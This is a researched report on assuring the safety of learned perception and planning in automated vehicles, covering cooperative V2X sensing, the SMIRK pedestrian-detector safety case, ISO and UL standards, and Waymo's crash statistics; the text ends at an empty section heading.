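# Safety assurance of learned perception and planning in automated driving, and what cooperative sensing changes

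## How driverless vehicles see and plan, and what cooperative sensing adds

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving while the system is active. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to work. For example, a robotaxi may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only within one part of one city. Vehicles with an ADS depend on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that other people can examine, that such a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

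Most driverless vehicles rely on their own sensors. With cooperative sensing, a vehicle also acts on data received over vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio from partners, which may be other vehicles or roadside units. Roadside units are fixed equipment beside the road that communicates with vehicles and may carry sensors. Engineers call the vehicle whose safety is in question the ego vehicle.

### The driving chain

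Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van parked at the kerb. Before the brakes respond, data must pass through several stages, which *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation.

Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which fog and rain hardly affect. None of the three can reliably detect objects through a van.

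Perception uses sensor data to estimate which objects are present, where they are, and how they are moving. In the first step, detection, a neural network marks part of the image, or a cluster of lidar points, as a pedestrian and attaches a position and a confidence score. While only a shoulder and one leg show past the van, that score may be low, and the software ignores detections that score below a threshold chosen by the engineers. Tracking then links the detections from successive frames. A single frame gives a position, but speed and direction require at least two, so tracking uses a little of the time available.

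Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. She may stop, run or turn back, so the software usually produces several possible paths. Ullrich and colleagues report that predictions lead to more aggressive driving when they take the vehicle's own plan into account, and so allow for the pedestrian reacting to the car, than when they leave it out. Planning uses the predictions to choose a path and speed, and control converts that choice into steering and braking.

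A vehicle travelling at speed v needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop, where t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. For example, at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), with half a second of delay and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 9 metres. If the pedestrian comes into view 8 metres ahead, the vehicle hits her at roughly 14 km/h, even though every stage has worked as intended. At 20 km/h, the same vehicle stops in about 5 metres.

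The most important decision may therefore come before there is anything to detect. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which perception reports the same free space ahead. One is a motorway with a queue in the next lane, and the other is a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other as lessons end, where children may cross between the parked vehicles. The vehicle should drive more slowly in the second scene, and a human driver would also know whether it was a school day. They judge that human drivers are still better at combining such clues.

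A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 closely matched the example. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes how a nine-year-old got out of a car queuing outside her school and crossed quickly between it and the large sport utility vehicle in front. A driverless car operated by Waymo, travelling the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph school zone, struck her and caused minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimated with a model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, assuming the same starting speed. The federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic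 Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into the choice of speed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the case, says investigators would ask whether the vehicle showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo's account mainly covers detection and braking, and does not settle that question about planning.

### Separate modules and end-to-end systems

In a modular design, engineers build detection, tracking, prediction and planning as separate parts with fixed interfaces between them. After a collision with a pedestrian, they can use the logs to find out whether the detector missed her, the tracker got her speed wrong or the planner reacted too late. Ullrich and colleagues note that fixed interfaces also let a developer assure the safety of each module separately, and replace one without assuring the whole system again, provided that each module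 performs to its specification.

The interfaces between modules have drawbacks. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the planner may receive a delayed or simplified summary of what the sensors recorded. A detector scores the same for detecting a pedestrian on the far pavement as for detecting one about to step into the road, although the second matters far more for planning.

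An end-to-end system is a single trained model that goes from sensor data to a driving path or to controls. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes such systems as simpler in design, with fewer components, but hard to interpret. Most current systems still produce intermediate results that engineers can inspect. Guan and colleagues describe many that keep internal maps, object lists or estimates of occupied space, with all of these parts trained together towards the final driving path. A separate program can also check a proposed path for collisions before the vehicle follows it. Even so, when the model fails it can be harder to tell which part was responsible, and joint training can produce shortcuts in which the model relies on the vehicle's own speed and route and makes little use of the camera images.

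Ullrich and colleagues found that modular designs still dominate in deployed vehicles, with jointly trained ones emerging at companies such as Tesla and Wayve. They also see the safety assurance argument for modular designs weakening, because newer planners feed their intentions back into prediction, and predictions feed back into perception. Modules that each pass their own tests may therefore still behave badly when connected in a loop.

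### Why learned components are hard to assure

A specification for brakes can state a maximum stopping distance from a given speed on a given surface, but nobody can define "pedestrian" as completely in terms of pixels or lidar points. A learned perception function relies instead on training examples, such as people with umbrellas, people in wheelchairs and people carrying a ladder. If the examples leave out some appearance, the function has a gap there that can't be traced to a mistake in any line of code. ISO 26262 covers electronic faults and ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short without any fault, but neither standard can supply the missing definition.

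Errors are also concentrated in rare conditions. Suppose that one pedestrian in 2,000 appears in an unusual way, and that the detector misses half of those. The overall miss rate rises by 0.025 percentage points, which would be hard to notice in an average over a large test set. Ullrich and colleagues describe road situations as a long-tailed distribution, with a few very common kinds and an open-ended number of rare ones that keeps growing as the world changes. Their examples from American streets include a driverless car that got stuck in wet concrete and others that failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. Developers usually add a dedicated function for each problem they find, such as software that recognises sirens, but each addition makes the system more complicated and does not help with new kinds of problems.

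Retraining a detector on new examples can change numerical values throughout the network, so a version that now recognises people with ladders may have become worse at something the old version handled well. Evidence about the old version therefore does not automatically apply to the new one. Developers also cannot assume that a software change has had its intended effect. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported in November 2026 that most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo said its fix was fully in place, though the company said it had received no citations since March.

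These points undermine modular assurance, which assumes that a module can be swapped safely if it meets its specification. A learned detector's specification is incomplete. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that developers must either ensure that the learned part makes no errors at all, or add a monitor that catches errors and intervenes in time. The first is not achievable for a pedestrian detector. The second requires developers to prove instead that the monitor works, and the monitor may depend on the same sensors and the same blocked view.

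### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Developers test driving software in two basic ways. In open-loop testing, they feed it recorded inputs and compare its output with the record. In the van example, the recording shows a human driver passing the van and braking when the pedestrian steps out. The software plans a path from that recording, and the test measures how far the plan is from what the driver did. The next recorded frame stays the same whatever the software plans. In closed-loop testing, the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. If the car had moved a metre further from the van, it would have seen the pedestrian sooner, and only a closed-loop test can measure that benefit.

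Open-loop tests are fast and repeatable and use real sensor data, but a plan's closeness to a human's path is weak evidence of how well the system drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven systems and finds no significant relation between path error and closed-loop driving score. The system whose plans lay closest to the recorded paths, with an average error of 0.73, had the second-worst driving score, 37.7 out of 100. The system with the highest driving score, 65.9, had an error of 0.92. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a small network matched the best systems of its time on a standard open-loop test, even though it was given only the car's own speed and acceleration and so had no information about pedestrians.

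Newer open-loop scores ask whether the planned path would be safe. One of them, from a benchmark called NAVSIM, has this form:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the vehicle avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable surface. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero. The bracket averages the time margin before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). Wang and colleagues found that this score ranked eight systems in almost the same order as closed-loop driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical order). The sample was small, and some rankings were reversed. SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, because its caution led to penalties for slowness.

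Developers who use closed-loop scores to judge safety also have to look at the collisions themselves. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.70 for driving too slowly. Under one of its two scoring protocols, slowness penalties accumulate, so two of them (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49) lower the score slightly more than one collision with a pedestrian.

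Putting people in front of an unproven vehicle is unacceptable, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of Bench2Drive's scoring, notes that safety therefore confines closed-loop evaluation to simulation. In a simulator the pedestrian looks and moves as programmed, and Guan and colleagues note that simulation alone cannot establish real-world validity. *DriveE2E* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, replaying the recorded movements of other road users while simulating what the ego vehicle senses from its current position. The view past the van then changes as the vehicle moves, but the pedestrian keeps walking at her recorded pace whatever the vehicle does.

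### A partner with a view behind the van

Better software cannot let the ego vehicle detect a person its sensors cannot reach, but a partner on the other side of the van may have a clear view. Huang, Liu and colleagues, in *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a child who runs out from behind a parked food truck. A second car sees the child and warns the first, which slows down in advance. In the arithmetic above, a warning that takes effect half a second sooner gives the vehicle another 4 metres, so it stops with about 3 metres to spare.

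When the ego vehicle relies on a partner's view of a pedestrian, the partner senses the pedestrian and sends the data with its own position and heading, and the ego vehicle converts the data into its own coordinates. If T_B is the matrix that converts the partner's coordinates into those of a shared map, and T_A does the same for the ego vehicle, a point p in the partner's data is at T_A⁻¹ T_B p in the ego vehicle's coordinates. An error in either vehicle's position or heading shifts the pedestrian's calculated position. If the partner's reported heading is wrong by one degree, a pedestrian 40 metres from the partner appears about 0.7 metres from her true position, which can be the difference between the pavement and the road. Delay also causes position errors. Huang and colleagues cite an end-to-end delay of about 100 milliseconds in moderate traffic, during which a person running at 3 metres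 per second covers 30 centimetres.

Partners can share data at three points in the processing chain, and the choice of point determines how much radio capacity they need. Dedicated Short-Range Communications, the older radio technology, carries less than 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) on a link, according to Huang and colleagues. Its successor, which builds on mobile phone technology, has 30 MHz of spectrum in the United States. Nearby vehicles have to share this capacity.

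In early fusion, the partner sends its raw lidar points or camera images, and the ego vehicle runs its own detector on both vehicles' data combined. This keeps the most information. A pedestrian who returns too few lidar points for either vehicle to detect alone may become detectable once the points are pooled. However, *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026) puts the data rate at up to gigabits per second, far more than these radios can carry.

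Intermediate fusion combines neural-network features, the arrays of numbers that a network computes on the way from raw data to detections. *CoSDH* (2025), which presents an intermediate fusion method, starts from 1,155 Mbit/s uncompressed. Compression reduced that to 72 Mbit/s, and sending only selected regions reduced it to about 2 Mbit/s, with almost no loss of accuracy in the researchers' own tests. In the example, the useful region is the patch behind the van. The obstacle is that a network can use only features it was trained to read. *SimBEV2X* (2026) reports a large drop in performance when partners use different feature-extracting networks. Two competing car makers would have to agree on a shared network, or on a way to translate between theirs, and revisit the agreement whenever either one retrained its network.

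Late fusion combines finished object lists. The partner runs its whole perception chain and sends a result such as "pedestrian, this position, this speed", so any object its detector misses is absent from the list. *From Features to Reference Points* (2025) gives a ceiling of 141 kilobytes per second (about 1.1 Mbit/s) and an average nearer 3 kilobytes for a method that sends only position, speed, size and similar attributes. Partners can use different sensors and software. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks*, add that late fusion copes better with poor connections but has less detail from which to recover an object that the individual vehicles missed.

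The smaller the message, the more the ego vehicle depends on its partner's perception. If the partner sends raw data, the ego vehicle's maker can test its own detector on those sensor readings, but an object list comes from a detector the maker has never tested and describes a place the ego vehicle cannot see.

### The question of proof

When a vehicle uses only its own sensors, one company can make the case for its safety, because that company chooses the sensors, trains or buys the detector, runs the tests and decides when to release an update. With cooperative sensing, the vehicle also uses data from a partner, which may be a rival's car or a roadside unit that a city bought from a contractor. Someone has to show that the partner detects pedestrians reliably in local conditions, that its reported position and clock are accurate, that its messages are genuine, and that all this remains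 true after the partner's software changes. The vehicle's maker can do little of this alone.

How much of this needs proving depends on what the ego vehicle does with the message. If it would drive past the van slowly enough to be safe anyway, and a warning only makes it slow down further, a missing message leaves it no worse off than before. A false warning causes needless braking, which has its own risks when other traffic is close behind. But if the vehicle keeps up its speed because no partner has reported anyone behind the van, its safety depends on equipment that may be broken, out of range or wrong. Ullrich and colleagues hold that a vehicle's independent judgement remains an essential fallback for when infrastructure fails, which favours using messages only to slow down further. Yet much of the appeal of shared sensing is that vehicles could keep up their speed instead of crawling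 past every obstruction.

With cooperative sensing, some of what a vehicle perceives comes from equipment its maker did not build, so every use of it on real roads requires deciding what safety evidence is needed and who must provide it.

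## A learned pedestrian detector and the standards that apply to it

SMIRK is an emergency-braking function that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. It is useful because outsiders can examine all of its safety evidence. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the code, 185 gigabytes of images and a complete safety case for the learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

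SMIRK is at level 1 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation from the engineering association SAE International, so it is not an ADS. It can brake, but a human driver does everything else, and much of its safety case depends on that driver.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. If that time is under 4 seconds (about 78 metres at 70 km/h with a stationary object), the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a widely used open-source detector. If YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few fixed rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If both checks pass, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

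Its ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, through open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, and there are no parked vehicles that could hide a pedestrian. At most one pedestrian is present, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### Hazards and integrity levels

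Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York and described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages, in which developers set the scope of the safety case, write requirements for the learned component, assemble the data, train the model, verify it on data not used to train it, and integrate it into the larger system. Each stage ends with a written argument and its evidence, 34 items in all. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS is for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release.

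The first stage needs a hazard analysis of the whole braking function, which car makers carry out under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. Its third part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (ISO, 2018), requires developers to define the function, identify and rate its hazards, and develop a safety concept. ISO is revising the 2018 edition.

Developers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would matter. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved could hardly prevent the harm. A table converts the three ratings into an ASIL, which determines how strictly the company must develop the part. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation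 Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table. When all three ratings are 1 or above, the result depends only on their sum: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM ("quality management"), which means the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

SMIRK's developers identified two hazards in their workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, for example when a car behind runs into the vehicle, and the driver cannot counteract it. For this reason, an earlier paper from the project, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), named ghost braking the main hazard.

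Borg and colleagues do not give exposure ratings or an ASIL, but the table can be applied to their hazards by assuming that both rate S3 and E4. A missed pedestrian, at C1, then totals 8 and gets ASIL B, while ghost braking, at C3, totals 10 and gets ASIL D. If the same detector were used in a vehicle with nobody at the wheel, a missed pedestrian would also be C3 and rise to ASIL D, even though the network and its error rate were unchanged. Abbaspour and colleagues say more generally that ratings may rise as drivers become less able to help.

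### Dangerous behaviour without a fault

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers the gaps that training examples leave in a detector. ISO 26262 does not, because these gaps are not malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by an inadequate specification or inadequate performance. The standard excludes functions with long-established test methods, such as airbags, and deliberate abuse of a feature by its user.

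The central term is the triggering condition. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by an association that writes standards for vehicle testing, describes it as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and so may lead to a hazardous event. Low sun might be a triggering condition for a camera, and an unfamiliar coat might be one for a detector. Developers look for such conditions, judge the consequences, and change the function if the risk is too high. They then test it on known unsafe scenarios. In a separate validation step, they search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter more.

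SMIRK shows how hard it is to search for unknown scenarios in simulation. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears in their simulated world unless a script puts it there. Their tests found unexpected reactions to the figures and shapes in the catalogue, but such tests cannot turn up anything outside it, such as a deer, a roadside scarecrow or a person dragging a suitcase. The tests also used fixed grids of speeds, distances and angles, and Borg and colleagues list automated searches for failures as future work.

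### Requirements, data and training

In the second AMLAS stage, developers turn the hazards into testable requirements. To limit missed pedestrians, SMIRK must recognise at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in at most one image. To limit ghost braking, it may produce at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres. It must also place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least ten images a second.

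The 93% figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the developers checked through a feasibility study and system tests that it suited SMIRK. They did not derive it from a tolerable rate of deaths or collisions per kilometre, so meeting it does not establish how often such a car would hit someone. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, because SMIRK is not designed to handle people sitting or lying on the road.

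The third stage concerns data. The developers wrote requirements for the images to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They then generated 4,928 short scenes with pedestrians, using eight figures from the simulator's catalogue: three women and three men in casual or business clothes, one boy, and one male construction worker. Each figure crossed the road or walked along it at several speeds, angles and distances. Another 100 scenes showed a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid or a cylinder crossing the road, to represent everything that is not a pedestrian.

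The mix of figures roughly follows the age and sex of pedestrians killed on Swedish roads, with more women added for fairness. That balance holds only for the data as a whole, because the developers assigned each figure to a single data set to test the detector on figures it had not been trained on. They trained it on a casual man, a businessman and a woman in business casual dress, with some images of the cylinder as a counterexample. The internal tests used a casual woman and a man in business casual dress. The final verification set had a businesswoman, the boy and the construction worker, so neither training nor internal testing included a child or anyone in work clothes. This makes the test demanding, but a company building a product would presumably want both in its training data.

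The fourth stage is training the detector and recording the choices behind it. One choice was the confidence threshold, which the developers set at 0.448. On images held back from the training data, where the shapes were cylinders, this threshold met the limit on false detections with some margin. On the internal test images, which had new figures and new shapes, false detections occurred in 0.42% of images, four times the limit, and most were of cones.

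### What the monitor caught and what it cost

The developers expected to need a monitor for such cases. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small set of numbers and then rebuilds it. It was trained only on the training images, so it rebuilds familiar images well but does badly on unfamiliar ones, which engineers call out-of-distribution. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection and SMIRK does not brake.

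When the autoencoder processed the whole camera image, the background obscured the differences between a person and a cone, so the developers gave it only the area around the detected object. At close range it could not reliably separate cylinders from people, so they switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. They also made SMIRK ignore an object for the rest of the scene once the monitor has rejected it.

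In the fifth stage, engineers from a company that had not worked on the detector tested it on the verification images. The table shows how many images SMIRK missed a pedestrian in, across all distances, with shares calculated from the published counts.

| Group | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 4,255 (2.1%) | 7,017 (3.5%) |
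| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Running | 56,846 | 716 (1.3%) | 1,882 (3.3%) |
| Walking | 145,866 | 3,538 (2.4%) | 5,134 (3.5%) |
| Partly outside the image | 1,031 | 165 (16.0%) | 226 (21.9%) |

As intended, the monitor rejected all the geometric shapes and cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. Most of the remaining 23 were real children far away whose bounding boxes the detector had drawn inaccurately. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area, so a "false" detection can be a child in the road for whom the car should brake.

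However, the monitor also added 2,762 missed images, all showing a pedestrian less than 50 metres away. Missed images in that range rose from 165 to 2,927. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the additional misses, or 92%. Borg and colleagues report the male subgroup's figures without commenting on them. The monitor rejects what does not resemble the training data, and it probably rejected the construction worker because he does not look much like the two men and a woman in everyday or office clothes used in training. In the terms of ISO 21448, his appearance is a triggering condition, because SMIRK does not brake for him even though nothing has broken and the detector has recognised him.

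The children's results have a different cause. Of the 4,329 misses, 4,035 involved children more than 80 metres away, where a child covers only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed children in 0.6% of images.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements on the verification images, but they give two limits for one of them. The requirement as written allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while the limit in the results is 3%. SMIRK with its monitor had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets only the 3% limit. The detector alone, at 0.13%, meets both, but it produces too many false detections to be used without the monitor.

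Borg and colleagues call pedestrians occluded when they are partly outside the image. They tested this by checking whether the box around the person touched the image's edge. This group doesn't include pedestrians half hidden by a vehicle, since the ODD has no vehicles.

### Braking in the simulator

In the sixth stage, the developers put the detector into the complete braking function and ran it in the simulator. Six variables, such as the pedestrian's appearance, distance and speed, gave 2,430 possible combinations. The developers chose 25 combinations that together include every pair of values, added 13 scenes with geometric shapes, and repeated all 38 with small random changes.

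SMIRK never braked for a shape, and in all 25 basic pedestrian scenes it started braking at the first possible moment. These included the four with the construction worker, so missing him in some images evidently did not stop it from braking in these scenes. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenes. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres ahead, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit her. Both count as passed tests because the test condition required SMIRK to start braking, not to prevent a collision.

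The second collision is odd because the car lost only one hundredth of a metre per second before impact. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared from 20 metres away would have slowed it to about 6 metres per second, or to under 12 even with half a second's delay. The tiny loss suggests that the brakes had almost no time to act, and Borg and colleagues do not explain why. Tests of the detector on single images could not have revealed this problem, which supports their argument that developers must test the whole function.

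AMLAS also requires developers to log the errors they expect in use and plan a response to each. SMIRK's planned response to anything the monitor rejects is to leave the driver in control.

Several other limits apply to the whole safety case. All the simulated pedestrians returned the same radar signal. The developers left out deliberate attacks, which ISO 21448 also excludes, and did not examine how SMIRK would interact with other assistance functions in the same car. They also say they have not analysed how their evidence would transfer to a real vehicle.

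### Standards for vehicles without a driver

SMIRK's safety case relies on the driver to keep the situation controllable when the system misses a pedestrian, and to take over when the monitor rejects an image. Neither argument is available for an automated driving system (ADS).

UL 4600 starts from that position. The third and most recent edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision or intervention. The standard is about the safety case, a focus that UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a departure from the organisation's usual standards. The developer has to argue convincingly, with evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The 2026 United Nations regulations on automated driving make such an argument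 a legal requirement. AMLAS covers one learned component and could supply one branch of the argument.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on design, verification, validation and the period after release for systems at SAE levels 3 and 4, which do all of the driving within their ODD. At level 3 a human must be ready to take over on request, and at level 4 the vehicle must reach a safe state by itself. The document exempts any ADS that was already in operation or under development when it came out in April 2025, and ISO had marked it for revision by the end of that year.

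Under either document, a function like SMIRK would need to respond differently to unfamiliar objects. When the radar reports something on a collision course and the monitor does not recognise it, an ADS has to treat it as an obstacle and slow down. This is sensible anyway, since a vehicle should avoid hitting a concrete cube as well as a person. The monitor's mistake about the construction worker would then lead to some unnecessary caution. But a vehicle that slows for everything unfamiliar will also slow for steam and plastic bags, so ghost braking becomes a problem again, and there is no driver to hold responsible if the system ignores an object instead.

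In December 2024, two years after SMIRK, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, specifically for learned components. ISO can issue a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full standard. The document extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their inadequate performance, but leaves hazard analysis to those two standards. Much of its content resembles AMLAS. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data through a separate life cycle, verify and validate the system, and assemble an assurance argument. ISO states that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for the document to set detailed requirements for acceptable risk, so each project has to make its own argument.

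It also covers what happens after release. Developers must collect field data, periodically re-evaluate the assurance argument, and validate and approve a model again after retraining it. SMIRK has run only in simulation and has no such evidence. ISO has already marked this first edition for revision.

### Perception parts rated below any ASIL

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that developers often wrongly exempt a part from further safety analysis because it is rated QM and so has no ASIL. They say a learned perception part with that rating can still behave dangerously, and that every learned perception part needs a full assessment under ISO 21448.

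Their example is a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception function checks whether the car is on a motorway. Suppose it mistakes a similar parallel road for the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car computes a bad path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. They rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, which gives QM. They say this is because the driver is responsible for checking where the feature is switched on. Under ISO 21448, as they apply it, any hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs an assessment of the remaining risk, however rare the situation.

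SMIRK supports the logical part of this argument. If a vehicle rarely met pedestrians (E2), a missed pedestrian would score 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and be classed as QM, even though it could be fatal. The monitor's treatment of the construction worker also shows that a system can behave dangerously without any malfunction. An ASIL concerns the consequences of malfunctions, so a low ASIL is not evidence that a trained model performs well.

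The evidence that parts rated QM cause real danger is much weaker. Abbaspour and colleagues describe no crash and measure no error rate. They assume, for the sake of discussion, that the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, and their case for further safety measures depends on that assumption. Their C2 rating is also open to doubt. It means that most drivers would correct the error in time, yet they write that drivers may not know where the feature is safe to use. If people with their hands off the wheel could not react in time, the rating would be C3, the total would be 7, and the function would have ASIL A. Part of the problem in this example may therefore be that the hazard was rated too low, which ISO 26262 already allows developers to correct. A higher ASIL would still not show that the perception function can tell the two roads apart.

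The requirements the paper then derives show how much work remains after a hazard is recognised. One allows the motorway check to be wrong no more than once in ten hours, or once in 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. The paper's example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event per million kilometres, so the requirement is strict enough only if at most one wrong answer in a thousand leads to such an event. The paper presents these numbers as illustrations and does not estimate how often a wrong answer has that result. SMIRK's 93% is likewise not linked to a collision rate. The case for assessing QM parts under ISO 21448 is sound, but an assessment establishes little until somebody measures how often a wrong output leads to harm.

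### One organisation in control

All of these methods assume that one organisation chooses the learned component's inputs, training data and monitor. AMLAS begins with a description of the system and its operating environment, which the developer must have. Under SMIRK's data requirements, every image must have the format of the ego vehicle's own camera and be taken from that camera's position. An image from a pole-mounted roadside camera would break both rules. The monitor depends on the same control, because an image counts as unfamiliar when it is unlike the images the monitor's developers chose.

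SMIRK was a joint project of several Swedish companies and a research institute, but they shared one repository, one set of requirements and one simulator. Borg and colleagues report that industrial partners were still very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply responsibility, and that legal discussions about liability can stall a project completely. They removed most of the traces of who had contributed what and added disclaimers. This was possible for a demonstrator, but a car maker that relies on another company's detector in traffic needs to know exactly who is responsible for it. Under ISO 26262, companies can agree to split an ASIL between the parts they each build.

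The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 includes interactions with AI elements outside the vehicle, and the document gives object detection by such elements as an example of something that can directly affect safety. It does not cover the development of those elements. ISO says that their developers can follow the safety guidance of their own field, or use the document as a reference where no such guidance exists. A city that installs a roadside unit can therefore train and update the unit's pedestrian detector without producing any of the evidence that ISO/PAS 8800 requires for the detector in the car.

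## Waymo's robotaxis: crash statistics, recalls and oversight in the United States

The crash record of a fleet that carries passengers is more direct evidence of safety than tests of a single component such as SMIRK's detector, because crashes depend on how well perception, prediction and planning work together. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 90% of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

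### How many miles are enough

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare even among human drivers. If a fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the probability of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when rm reaches 3.0. If a fleet has driven m miles without a death, its true rate is therefore below 3.0/m with 95% confidence.

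In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, applied this to the national rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

3.0 / 1.09 × 100 million = 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At NHTSA's 2024 estimate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 250 million miles, which Waymo has now exceeded.

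However, the national rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that human drivers on the surface streets of four metropolitan areas where Waymo operates were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles between 2021 and 2024, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts vehicles, not deaths, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts twice. Against this rate, a fleet with no fatal crashes needs only 3.0 / 2.2 × 100 million = 136 million miles.

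The formula for zero fatal crashes doesn't apply to Waymo, because its cars have been in at least one. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. With one fatal crash, the 3.0 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the required distance rises to 215 million miles. With two, they become 6.30 and 286 million miles. At the human rate used in the formula, drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's whole distance. That is more than 4.74 but less than 6.30, so Waymo's mileage would be enough to show a lower rate if its cars had been in one fatal crash, but not two, whoever caused them. Waymo considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them as a separate category.

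### Two comparisons with human drivers

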